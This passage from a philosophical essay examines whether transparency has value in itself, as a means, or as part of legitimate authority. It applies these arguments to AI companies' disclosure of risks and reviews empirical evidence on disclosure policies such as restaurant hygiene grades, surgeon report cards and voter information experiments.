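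The claim that knowledge is valuable for its own sake needs limits. Few people would think that knowing how many commas were in a ministry's files made a life go better. Someone who holds that all knowledge is valuable for its own sake also has to count knowing how to attack a hospital's computers as a gain, though a small one compared with the harm. Knowledge more plausibly has this value when it concerns matters that are important to the person who has it. Anyone who defends openness on this ground then has to show that the particular information matters to the people who would receive it.

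Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, accepts that transparency is valuable as a means to knowledge, which he thinks is good in itself, but he also argues that we have a duty of transparency. His position shows that someone can treat transparency as a duty without holding that it is valuable in itself.

He starts from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties and can know them without deriving them from a single principle. Ross's list included:

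- fidelity, such as keeping promises
- reparation for past wrongs
- gratitude
- beneficence
- self-improvement
- justice
- non-maleficence, or not harming others

Ross called these duties "prima facie", by which he meant something close to a pro tanto reason, though the phrase suggests a first impression that might prove mistaken.

Hayes argues that a duty of transparency follows from some of Ross's duties, including beneficence and justice. Policing offers a possible example. He describes a test of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. Lum and Isaac compared its results on drug crime using health data and arrest records. With the arrest records, the predicted risk was concentrated in low-income areas. Police who followed those predictions could send more patrols to people they had already policed too heavily. If officials have a duty to prevent such unfairness, they also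 have a duty to let people know enough about the program to detect the unfairness.

That argument makes transparency sound like a means to justice, in which case the substitution argument could show that the duty lapses wherever an auditor would do the job better. Hayes can answer that a duty derived from another duty need not be a duty to use a means. For example, a man who promised to return a book on Friday has a duty to do so because he has a duty to keep his promises, but returning the book is how he keeps this promise, not a cause of his keeping it. Similarly, telling a defendant what he is accused of may be part of treating him justly.

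This answer won't cover every disclosure. If officials should publish a document only because publishing it would benefit people, they have no such duty when it would benefit nobody. Hayes describes the duty of transparency as overridable but ineradicable, meaning that stronger duties can justify secrecy without cancelling the reason for openness. That claim is convincing where openness is part of justice or keeps a promise, but harder to defend where the duty comes from beneficence alone, unless the knowledge itself counts as a benefit.

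Hayes also disagrees with Turilli and Floridi, who regard transparency as a condition that can help or impair ethical principles. He agrees that transparency is a state of affairs that makes knowledge possible, but thinks we should bring it about as a matter of ethical principle. The views differ when an institution is justified in keeping secrets, because on Hayes's view it still has a reason to disclose as much as it safely can.

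### Whether disclosure causes respect or expresses it

Hayes builds on a Kantian tradition in which honesty and openness are ways of respecting people's ability to reason and choose. One can state an argument from respect without relying on the value of knowledge:

1. We should treat people as capable of judging for themselves.
2. Someone who hides facts that bear on a person's life, in order to control what she thinks or does, fails to treat her in that way.
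3. So we owe people openness about such facts.

On one reading, disclosure causes respect, because officials who know that citizens will read their reasons may come to take those citizens seriously. This effect would be good, but it would make openness valuable as a means, like the other benefits on Bentham's list, and evidence could show that it doesn't happen.

On another reading, disclosure expresses respect, much as saying thank you expresses gratitude rather than producing it in the speaker. If so, an arrangement without openness could have equally good results and still lack something that matters.

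However, people can show respect in other ways, and disclosure can fail to show any. An agency that releases 900 unsorted pages late on a Friday discloses a great deal but treats its readers with contempt. An official who can't release a file but meets the family, explains why and answers their questions may show them more respect. If openness matters only because it expresses respect, another gesture might express it better.

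The best reply is that some concealment is disrespectful no matter what gestures accompany it. Suppose a man hides his wife's worrying test result so that she won't cancel their holiday. He may be affectionate and attentive throughout the trip, but he has made a decision that was hers to make. His disrespect lies in his reason for hiding the result, and kind gestures can't substitute for the information he withheld.

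This reply also narrows the conclusion. The wife would have no complaint if he had hidden a birthday present, and a patient has none when a hospital refuses to show her someone else's records. Respect rules out concealment used to manage people, and it requires those who keep a secret to have a reason they could give to the people affected. This doesn't support a general duty to publish, but it does support second-order publicity, because people can't ask for the reason if they don't know that the secret exists.

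A company that publishes information only because the law requires it may express no respect by doing so. Someone who thinks people have a right to the information can still say that the company has given them what it owed, just as a debtor who pays under a court order has still paid the debt.

### From a person judged to a public at risk

Colaner, Vaassen and Hayes mostly discuss people subject to algorithmic decisions, but the ordinary reader of a system card has no such decision to contest.

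Hayes describes a case that falls between the two. Palantir, a software company, supplied American police departments with a tool that maps the people, cars and phones connected to someone the police have dealt with. The map can include relatives and colleagues with no police record, whom the sociologist Sarah Brayne calls a "secondary surveillance network". These people have no decision to contest, but an institution has acquired some power over them without their knowledge. If they have a claim to know about it, people can have a claim to information even when no decision has been made about them.

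The argument from participation can apply to the public collectively, since citizens who want a say in how much risk AI companies may impose need to know something about that risk. Vaassen's argument applies less well, because most people could do little with the results of a dangerous capability evaluation beyond updating their software. The argument from knowledge applies only weakly, because we aren't owed an explanation of everything worth understanding.

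The argument about risk needs the least adjustment, because it already concerned a group whom nobody had judged. People inside the industry take the danger seriously. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. If a company's leaders believed this and kept it to themselves, the public would have the same complaint as the ferry passengers, with far more at stake.

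The complaint about concealment depends on what the company believed and what it allowed others to believe. A ferry captain who thinks the seal is failing but assures the passengers that everything is fine deceives them even if the seal turns out to be sound. A sceptic may answer that such estimates are guesses, and that people have no right to hear every guess. A company need not publish each employee's fears, but it can still deceive people about a risk it believes is real.

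The public's claim on these grounds is also limited. The residents of Manfredonia needed to know that the factory used dangerous chemicals, how likely an accident was and what it could do to them, but they did not need the engineering drawings. The same reasoning gives people a strong claim to know that a model can break into well-defended computers, how the company found out and how it has responded, but no comparable claim to the working attack.

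An official can explain a decision to one defendant in private, but a company that publishes to everyone also publishes to people who want to do harm. The people they might harm also have rights, which may be the same rights that justified disclosure.

*Guerra* does not settle who owes the information. The residents won their case against Italy, and the factory's owner was not a party to it. Human rights law mainly binds states, so a person who relies on it may have a better claim against a regulator than against the company. The moral argument applies more directly to the company, which creates the risk and knows most about it.

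### When a company says that disclosure is a duty

Companies sometimes describe disclosure as a duty. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic wrote that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", as Salon reported. In the next sentence, it gave a reason based on consequences, saying that risks would grow with the models' abilities unless developers and society's defenders acted to make the models safer. The company may have meant that it owed people this information, or only that a responsible developer publishes what helps to prevent harm.

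Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also wrote of a duty in the foreword to the company's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, but it was a duty to ensure that Anthropic's models are "robustly safe", as Davis reports. A company could in principle fulfil that duty without telling anyone how. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has defended disclosure laws for their results, arguing that they let the public and scientists see emerging risks and that they provide evidence for better legislation.

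A company that says it owes the public an account of its work commits itself to publishing even when publication doesn't help. It can't stop merely because the account has become embarrassing or expensive, or include only the flattering facts. If it withholds something, it owes the public a better reason than its own convenience.

A company that thinks it owes people the truth should also correct its mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had revised the conclusion of its first Risk Report, from February 2026. The company raised its rating of the risk from its models in that period from "very low" to "low", because the original report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on the models. But a company might also make such a correction to gain a reputation for honesty, so this one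 doesn't reveal which view Anthropic holds.

A public statement may create a duty of openness where none existed. Ross includes fidelity, which covers keeping promises, among his prima facie duties, and a company that promises regular, honest reports gives people a reason to expect them. The public's claim to those reports doesn't depend on whether openness has final value. How much the company has promised depends on its wording, and "a responsibility to disclose" doesn't specify how much it will disclose or when.

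Anthropic's legal form is weaker evidence of a duty to be open than it might seem. The company is a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic writes "requires us to balance" shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says, more weakly, that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to do so. Neither statement mentions what directors must tell the public. Willison (2026) points out that such a company doesn't have to file the yearly public documents that American tax authorities require of non-profits. Delaware does require a report on the public benefit at least every two years, but the report goes to the stockholders.

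The standard for such a report is also loose. Experts told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Delaware law lets stockholders with large enough holdings sue if the directors fail to balance the interests as required, but it gives members of the public no right to sue if they think the company has not given the account it owes.

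## The view that transparency is part of legitimate authority

When Romans demanded to see one of the emperor Caligula's laws, he posted it in a narrow place, in letters so small that nobody could copy it (Suetonius, retold in Bruno 2017, *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*). A law that nobody can read works badly, because people break it without knowing. Many would add that Caligula had no right to punish anyone under it, even if it was a good law and most people happened to obey it. If they are right, a law's openness to the people it binds is part of its authority over them.

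The constitutive view of transparency extends this idea from laws to power in general. Power is legitimate when those who use it have the right to do so. Unlike a court, for example, a protection racket has no right to fine anyone. If openness is part of having that right, and legitimate power is worth having, then openness has constitutive value. But as Bruno points out, a duty to publish laws does not imply a duty to be open about how they are made or how wars are fought, so defenders of the view have to explain what must be open and why.

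### Kant's and Rawls's publicity conditions

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), this test is a thought experiment about an ideal, rational public and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. It applies to the principle, not to the act or the agent's motives. A principle can pass the test and still be unjust.

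In one of Kant's examples, a large state plans to annex a smaller one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this plan, small states would unite against it and other powers would compete for the smaller state, so the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan was unjust. But a state strong enough to ignore everyone else could announce the same plan without any trouble. And if police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid would fail even though there was nothing unjust about it.

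The philosopher David Luban suggests that such a failure counts against a principle only if it results at least partly from morally justifiable grounds. This deals with both cases, since the small states have good reason to resist and the mafia does not, but it means we have to know who has good reason to object before we can use the test.

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted more actual openness. Under his idea of "public reason", people should justify the use of political power only by reasons that they can reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal, to accept. He also thought that principles of justice should serve as a public standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this publicity condition into three requirements:

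- The principles must still work when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does.
- People must be able to find out what the principles require of them.
- People must be able to check whether others comply, at least in general.

Rawls's condition requires openness about principles, the reasons for them and the general level of compliance, but not about every act, because people can judge general compliance without monitoring individuals. For example, residents can tell how well people obey a rule against litter by looking at the street.

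The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice doesn't require such a public standard. In wartime Britain, people felt bound to do their bit, though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Cohen thought an honest effort was enough. Defenders of Rawls can reply that a public standard matters more as people's burdens grow relative to the benefits, because someone who makes a large sacrifice needs to know that she has to make it and that others aren't exploiting her. By the same reasoning, a state that can imprison people needs a clearer public standard than a couple sharing the housework.

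### What representation, liberty and equality require

Kant and Rawls give little guidance on which documents a ministry should release. Bruno gives more in his Harvard doctoral dissertation. He derives duties of openness from representation, liberty and equality, and argues that the same ideals also permit secrecy. In his view, these duties don't depend on good results. Officials can owe people information even if it does nothing to remedy an injustice, and they must also explain what they release.

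People who act in the public's name owe it an account of their final decisions, standing policies and past performance, but not a record of every conversation. Legislators may draft a schools bill in private, for example, but must publish it when they introduce it. They may also negotiate in private on three conditions: the public knows who is taking part, the negotiators promptly publish the result, and people have time to debate any major proposal before the final decision. In the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, American officials reportedly showed draft texts to large corporations but not to labour representatives. Bruno thinks the officials broke the first condition to the extent that they hid who had seen the drafts.

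Anyone who infringes a basic liberty must make the infringement knowable, along with the facts people need to judge whether it was justified. For drone killings, Bruno thinks governments should publish their rules for choosing targets while those rules are in force. They could keep strikes secret beforehand but should publish each one's general location and death toll afterward. Liberty also protects some secrets, such as a citizen's vote and often an anonymous speaker's identity.

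The ideal of equality requires openness about unequal influence, such as large campaign donations and paid lobbying. Disclosure may do little to reduce the inequality, but it lets citizens decide whether to tolerate it. Sometimes secrecy serves equality better. Orchestras, for example, began hiring many more women after they put a screen between auditioning musicians and the selection committee.

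### Secrets under a public rule

Some policies that a democracy wants would fail if carried out openly. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argued that secrecy can be legitimate in such cases if the decision to keep the secret is itself open to public debate, a condition called second-order publicity. In an earlier book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann had argued that the reasons for political actions, and the information people need to assess them, should be public. They treated openness as the normal rule, which strong enough reasons could override. Bruno, whose dissertation Thompson supervised, agrees that secrecy needs a public justification but thinks this view makes secrecy look more exceptional than it is, since secret ballots and private deliberation are routine in democracies.

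A county's police might use unmarked cars to catch dangerous drivers. Publishing the number plates would make the cars useless, but the county council can still debate in public whether to use them, for which offences, and how a woman driving alone at night can tell a police officer from an impostor. The council might allow the cars for speeding and drunk driving, require the officers to wear uniform, and review the policy each year using published figures on stops, crashes and complaints in each district. A driver ticketed by officers in an unmarked car would not have known that the police were there, but she could have known that they might be, and why, and she could have argued against the policy.

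Suppose the police chief privately tells his officers to use the cars only in one poor district, because people there rarely contest their fines. The number plates are no more secret than before, but residents can no longer judge the rule the police are following. The chief's principle would also fail Kant's test with Luban's amendment, because residents who heard of it would have good reason to resist it. The yearly figures give them a way to find out about his instruction. Second-order publicity therefore requires some facts as well as a rule, because otherwise people may debate a policy the police have abandoned.

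The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. An occasional lie might do good, for example, but if everyone accepted that useful lies were permissible, the general sentiment against lying would weaken. An instrumentalist who agreed with Sidgwick about the effects would have no objection in principle to officials acting on his advice. But anyone who thinks that legitimate secrecy requires second-order publicity would have to object, because the public never gets to judge the rule that allows officials to deceive it.

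A published rule can also be too vague to judge. Nobody could learn much from a government's promise to keep secrets only when the public interest requires it. Before Edward Snowden's leaks, Americans could read the law that let courts order companies to hand over records relevant to a foreign intelligence investigation, but not a secret court's ruling that "relevant" records could in principle include all records. Bruno would have governments publish such rulings and the number of people whose privacy the agencies infringe, but not the names of current surveillance targets.

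When an American agency can't even admit that a secret exists, it may give a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that it holds a document. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to reject a public rule allowing such replies, so long as people can debate the grounds for them and there are procedural checks. The rule should be specific enough for a citizen to describe a secret it wouldn't allow. A rule that allows the reply when admitting a document exists would reveal an informant meets this standard, but one that allows it "when the public interest requires it" does not.

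*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence in light of the content-independence of political authority. People normally have reason to obey a court order because a court made it, whether or not they agree with it. For the same reason, citizens could perhaps accept decisions they haven't seen, but they would still need some assurance that a body with the right to decide had made the decision and had stayed within its powers. Second-order publicity can provide part of that assurance.

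### Why legitimacy needs openness

An instrumentalist will ask why power has to be open to be legitimate. If the answer is that secret power tends to become corrupt or incompetent, openness is only a means. Some arguments for publicity do treat it as a means. Rawls argued that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just, so public principles help just institutions last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument "purely instrumental".

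Rawls's work also suggests two arguments of another kind. One appeals to political autonomy, a citizen's interest in understanding and endorsing the justification for the constraints she lives under. She can't endorse a justification she has no way of learning. The other appeals to civic friendship, a good that citizens share when they knowingly maintain just institutions together. Musicians who couldn't hear one another would miss a similar good, even if the audience heard a perfect performance.

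If a government's authority depends on people having some real say in what it does, their access to the relevant information is part of that authority. Suppose people vote yes or no on a proposal sealed in an envelope, and by luck choose what they would have chosen after reading it. They get the result they would have wanted, but they haven't really decided anything about the proposal, because knowing what the question is is part of deciding it.

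The debate about drones illustrates the practical difference. In a 2013 speech, President Obama defended his government's conduct by arguing that it had briefed Congress. An instrumentalist would ask how well Congress had used the information. Bruno thinks that even good oversight would not have been enough, because the government owed its justification to the public. But even Bruno sometimes relies on consequences. He argues for hiding jurors' names partly because jurors might decide differently if they expected the public to learn how they had voted.

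The instrumentalist can also accept that openness is part of self-government but deny that self-government has any value apart from its results. On this view, we could give up both if a closed government reliably ruled better. Some philosophers similarly doubt that citizens have a weighty interest in political autonomy. So the constitutive view is distinct from the instrumental one, but it depends on a separate argument for the value of self-government. It also gives no reason to publish information that has nothing to do with anyone's use of power.

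### Companies without public office

These arguments mostly concern governments, which claim a right to command the public, as companies do not. A company's customers can usually go elsewhere, its staff have a right to confer in private, and, as Heald notes, freedom of information laws don't cover private businesses. On this view, a company whose products endanger people owes them safer products and perhaps compensation. The state owes them open and competent regulation, and the regulator, unlike the company, must have legitimate authority.

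Bruno thinks private organisations can have duties of openness too, especially large and powerful ones. In his view, anyone who infringes liberty has a duty to justify it, including a company that runs a prison or an employer who threatens workers for organising. He thinks technology companies owe the public a clear explanation of how they store, search, sell and share personal data, even if most users would sign up anyway, and that fifty pages of fine print are not enough. He also thinks companies that pay lobbyists must disclose it, because they have an influence over the law that few citizens can match.

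Bruno's account is harder to apply to the dangers of AI. He requires a justification when someone actually infringes a basic liberty, but a company that releases a dangerous model may never harm anyone. His argument therefore covers a company's use of personal data more clearly than the chance that criminals will misuse its model.

A defender of wider duties can point out that OpenAI is deciding on other people's behalf. It both wrote the definition of "Critical" and judged that Astra met it, and that judgement affects people who have never used its products. Unlike a dissatisfied bank customer, who can change banks, a hospital can't opt out of attacks that criminals carry out with someone else's model. When a company decides how much risk such people must bear, it is doing something close to governing them. Rawls's condition would then require it to publish its thresholds, its reasons for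 them and enough evidence to show whether it keeps to them.

A sceptic can answer that private decisions often affect strangers. A firm that closes a town's only factory may ruin the town, but it does not govern it. If power over people's lives were enough to create a duty of publicity, almost every large business would have one. This is a good reason not to treat companies as governments, but it is less convincing where no public authority has decided how much risk is acceptable, because the company's own rule may then be the only one.

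Even then, the company need not reveal everything. Ganapini (2021), in *Transparency as design publicity*, summarises a proposal by Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò for decision-making algorithms. They want the public to know an algorithm's goals, how its designers put those goals into mathematical form, what trade-offs they made between values, and how they tested the result. People could then assess whether decisions based on the algorithm were justified. An AI company could similarly publish its rule for withholding dangerous test results and the evidence it can safely release.

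But publishing a rule does not give the public control over it. Residents who dislike the policy on unmarked cars can vote out the council. People who dislike a company's rule on secrecy can criticise it, and customers can leave, but neither group can make the company change the rule. The public would have that power only if a legislature set the rule or appointed a regulator to set it.

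## Whether disclosure produces accountability: evidence from government, health care and markets

Anyone who defends openness by its results is predicting what people will do with information. Suppose a city wants to improve its care homes by publishing inspection reports. The city has to release the reports, the reports have to reach families choosing a home, and the families have to understand them. Some families then have to choose differently, and the homes with bad reports have to respond by improving their care rather than refusing residents who are hard to look after. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five would succeed together only about one time in three.

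Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call the later part of this chain the "action cycle". As their Transparency Policy Project at Harvard describes it, people who receive new facts change what they think and do, and the organisations that disclosed those facts then change to keep their competitive advantage. Self-interest drives the cycle, although a government usually has to force the disclosure that starts it. The information also has to become part of people's everyday decisions, which is hard to achieve.

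In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international transparency policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Companies and agencies also look for loopholes, so the rules have to be updated to close them.

The chain can also be shorter. A restaurant owner may clean her kitchen before any customer has read her grade, because she expects customers to read it. A journalist or campaigner may act on information that most citizens never see.

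### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the county had not required owners to show customers the results.

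Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about five per cent. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about five per cent more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

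The hospital figures mattered because inspectors might have started marking more generously once a bad grade could cost an owner money. If fewer diners were falling ill, the kitchens had probably become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up. They had planned to build on it with a randomised trial in Seattle and the surrounding county, but they calculated that random variation in food poisoning admissions would make even a 20 per cent effect hard to detect there. To find out why Los Angeles looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak, and admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were falling well before the first grade card appeared. When the researchers applied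 the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The original model also wrongly assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When the researchers corrected this and used a better comparison group, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the fall relative to California as a whole, but reported that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the county's rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, objected that their data began in 1995, too late to capture the peak of the outbreak, and that adding two earlier years removed any sign of an effect. Grading may well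 have influenced the neighbouring counties, since a restaurant chain could apply one standard everywhere, but that can't explain a decline that began more than three years before grading.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so as far as anyone knows, diners did read the grades and act on them. How restaurants responded remains uncertain, because higher scores could come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Daniel Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

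Many governments had already relied on the illness figure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. The researchers also point out that *Full Disclosure* treated restaurant grading as its model of good disclosure, based on the Los Angeles evidence alone.

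*Digitizing Disclosure* reports a later experiment that gives better evidence about the diners. The experiment, run with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to those with higher scores. A warning on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. The warning seems to have worked because it appeared on pages people were already using to decide where to eat and took no effort to interpret.

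### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar figures that November. Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon knows things about a patient that aren't in the data. If she thinks a patient is more likely to die than the state's formula predicts, she can protect her figures by declining to operate.

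Between 1989 and 1992 the adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in New York fell from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent, according to a study by Hannan and colleagues that *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes as among the most influential in the field. But this rate covers only people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the most fragile patients, the published rate can fall even as more of those patients die.

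Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They used records on about 1.8 million of these patients from 1987 to 1994, taken from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, and studied elderly bypass patients separately. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so if the bypass group became healthier while the heart attack group did not, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients to operate on.

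Bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4 to 5 per cent healthier relative to patients elsewhere, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5 per cent. Spending on them also rose. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since only one of the two versions of the analysis showed a significant increase. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run. They mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals later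 took steps to improve, but they could not test this because their study period ended in 1994.

The report cards did achieve one of their aims. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues use as a rough sign of quality. Someone was apparently acting on the information, though it may not often have been the patients. *Professional autonomy and surveillance* cites evidence that patients generally don't use published performance data to make decisions. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a survey in which cardiologists, who refer patients for heart surgery, said that after two decades of public reporting they did not discuss surgeons' scores with their patients.

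Surgeons changed what they did anyway. Fear for her reputation can make a surgeon react before any patients leave. In one survey, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for the bypass but not for the aorta repair.

Leivaditis and colleagues reviewed research up to January 2026 and think that public reporting has brought modest improvements overall, and that its most consistently documented harm is the avoidance of high-risk patients. Their review is narrative and did not formally assess bias in the studies it covers, so the finding of modest improvement should not be given much weight. They also describe a partial remedy. Some authorities stopped counting patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood after a heart attack in the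 published figures, and surgeons and other doctors then became less reluctant to treat them. If the rule change caused this, publishing slightly less complete figures was better for patients.

### Voters, journalists and a ruling party

Bentham expected publicity to help voters judge their representatives. In 2019, Thad Dunning and colleagues published the largest test of this idea, a group of coordinated experiments known as Metaketa I. Researchers planned seven randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda, but could not complete the one in India. Shortly before an election, they gave some voters information about how the incumbent politician or party had performed, and compared them with voters who had not received it.

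Overall, the information had no detectable effect on how people voted, whether the news about the incumbent was better or worse than they had expected. The researchers gave it directly to voters, so the problem seems to lie between receiving the information and acting on it. There was also little sign that voters changed their minds about how honest or hard-working the politicians were. The teams agreed on their main analysis before they saw any results. This makes the null finding more credible than one drawn from separately published studies, because journals are more likely to publish striking successes than null results.

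Politicians can be held to account in ways other than voting. In 2009 the British public learned how members of parliament had used their expenses. Meijer and colleagues cite two detailed studies that found the scandal had little effect on voting. But ministers resigned, and a record number of members stood down at the next election. Some may have been ashamed, under pressure from their parties, or afraid that voters would punish them, though voters mostly didn't.

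Britain's freedom of information law played a part in that scandal, but so did journalists, appeal bodies, the courts and, in the end, a leak. Fewer than one citizen in 1,000 makes a request under the law. Meijer and colleagues report figures in which journalists made a third of the requests to local government and businesses made another 22 per cent. Most of the news stories that result from requests concern matters such as planning and car parking. Judging the law by how many ordinary people use it would miss most of what it does, because a resident can benefit from a reporter's request without knowing that anyone made it.

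Publicity can also give power to the wrong audience. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran (2012) tested the effect of publicity in Vietnam, where the Communist Party controls who can stand for the National Assembly. An online newspaper published profiles of randomly chosen delegates, with transcripts and scorecards of the questions they had asked ministers. On average, the profiles made no difference to how delegates performed. But in provinces where more people used the internet, the profiled delegates participated less in debates and were less likely to return to the assembly.

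The finding about internet use came from further analysis, so it is less certain than the average result. But it fits the situation of a delegate whose career depends on the party. If critical questions to ministers are easy to find online, it is safer for the delegate to ask milder ones. The profiles may therefore have made delegates more accountable to the party.

### Monitoring clinics in Uganda

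The most encouraging experiment on public services took place in rural Uganda, where Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson (2009) randomly chose half of 50 health centres for a programme of community monitoring. Residents received report cards on their centre's performance and discussed them at meetings. Staff also met, and the two groups then agreed on a plan that residents could check. A year later, more people were using these centres than the others, and in the communities they served, children weighed more and deaths among children under five were about a third lower.

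If those results could be repeated elsewhere, disclosure combined with a few meetings would be one of the cheapest ways to save children's lives. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a programme modelled closely on the original at 376 health centres in 16 districts and surveyed more than 14,000 households. The programme slightly improved the quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction, but it did not increase the use of the centres or reduce child deaths. The researchers also did not find that residents' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment.

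The later trial deserves more weight because it was more than seven times as large. Even where child mortality is high, deaths are infrequent enough that an estimate based on 50 centres can easily be wrong. Conditions may also have changed between the trials, and a programme that helps very bad clinics might do less for better ones. In the larger trial, giving residents the information and a chance to discuss it did not lead them to put pressure on staff. A mother who learns that her clinic performs badly may have no other clinic within walking distance, and may not want to quarrel with the nurse who will treat her children.

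### When disclosure worked

Disclosure worked best where people could easily act on it. A diner who sees a C grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, and the owner loses the price of a meal. The grade is simple, diners see it when they are choosing where to eat, and each can act alone. A voter in the Metaketa trials had only one vote, and many other considerations affected how to cast it. In Britain, the people who acted on disclosures were reporters and campaigners who already knew how to use documents.

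Pressure on the organisation is not enough. The surgeons cared a great deal about their published figures, but turning away a frail patient is an easier way to improve a death rate than becoming a better surgeon. Disclosure helps only if doing better work is the easiest way to improve the published results. Even the restaurants may not meet that condition, because an owner could gain from persuading an inspector to overlook the mouse droppings.

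Leslie himself doubted that grades would work as well for American health plans. Some customers want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price, so one grade can't give them all the information they need. He also worried that insurers would work towards the best grade even if its criteria were not right for them (Stanford GSB, 2005).

These conditions are plausible, but only a handful of cases support them, and the Los Angeles evidence is weaker than it was when Fung, Graham and Weil wrote. Someone designing a new disclosure rule should test whether these conditions hold before spending much money.

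### How citizens rank transparency

People might still want openness where it achieves little. Schnell, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Citizens Want to 'See' the State* using Q methodology, in which people rank a set of items against one another and researchers look for groups with similar rankings. The method suits the study of values because it makes people choose between them. Almost everyone will say transparency is important, but fewer will rank it above safety or fairness.

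In an article for the LSE, the researchers explain that they asked 700 people to rank 38 public values and to say briefly why they had chosen as they did. Four outlooks emerged:

- "Regime guardians" put law and order first and valued openness as a check on government.
- "Democratic humanists" wanted a government that serves and includes people, and valued openness for keeping it to that purpose.
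- "Civic scientists" wanted decisions based on evidence that the public can see.
- "Virtue professionals" cared most about officials' good conduct, and treated transparency as a virtue and not as a mechanism for producing something else.

On the whole, people regarded transparency as important but not as the most important value. The researchers also asked about five kinds of transparency, including disclosure, a right to information, and dialogue with citizens. People most valued candour, which means being frank and sincere, and it was also the kind least connected with their other values. A ministry that puts thousands of spreadsheets online but gives evasive answers would therefore neglect what most of these people wanted.

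A ranking shows how much people value a thing, not whether they value it as an end, so the virtue professionals' ranking does not establish that openness has final value. The first three groups seem to value openness largely for its effects on government. All four groups might rank candour highly because they value honesty for its own sake, or because an honest official is useful whatever they want from the state.

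Researchers could try to separate these explanations by asking people to compare a candid government with an evasive one that achieved the same results. But even people who valued candour for its own sake could be wrong to do so. Most people in some societies have valued family honour for its own sake, and that did not justify killing for it. Widely shared attitudes give philosophers a reason to take a value seriously, but philosophers still need an argument that the attitudes are justified.

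### What a null result means

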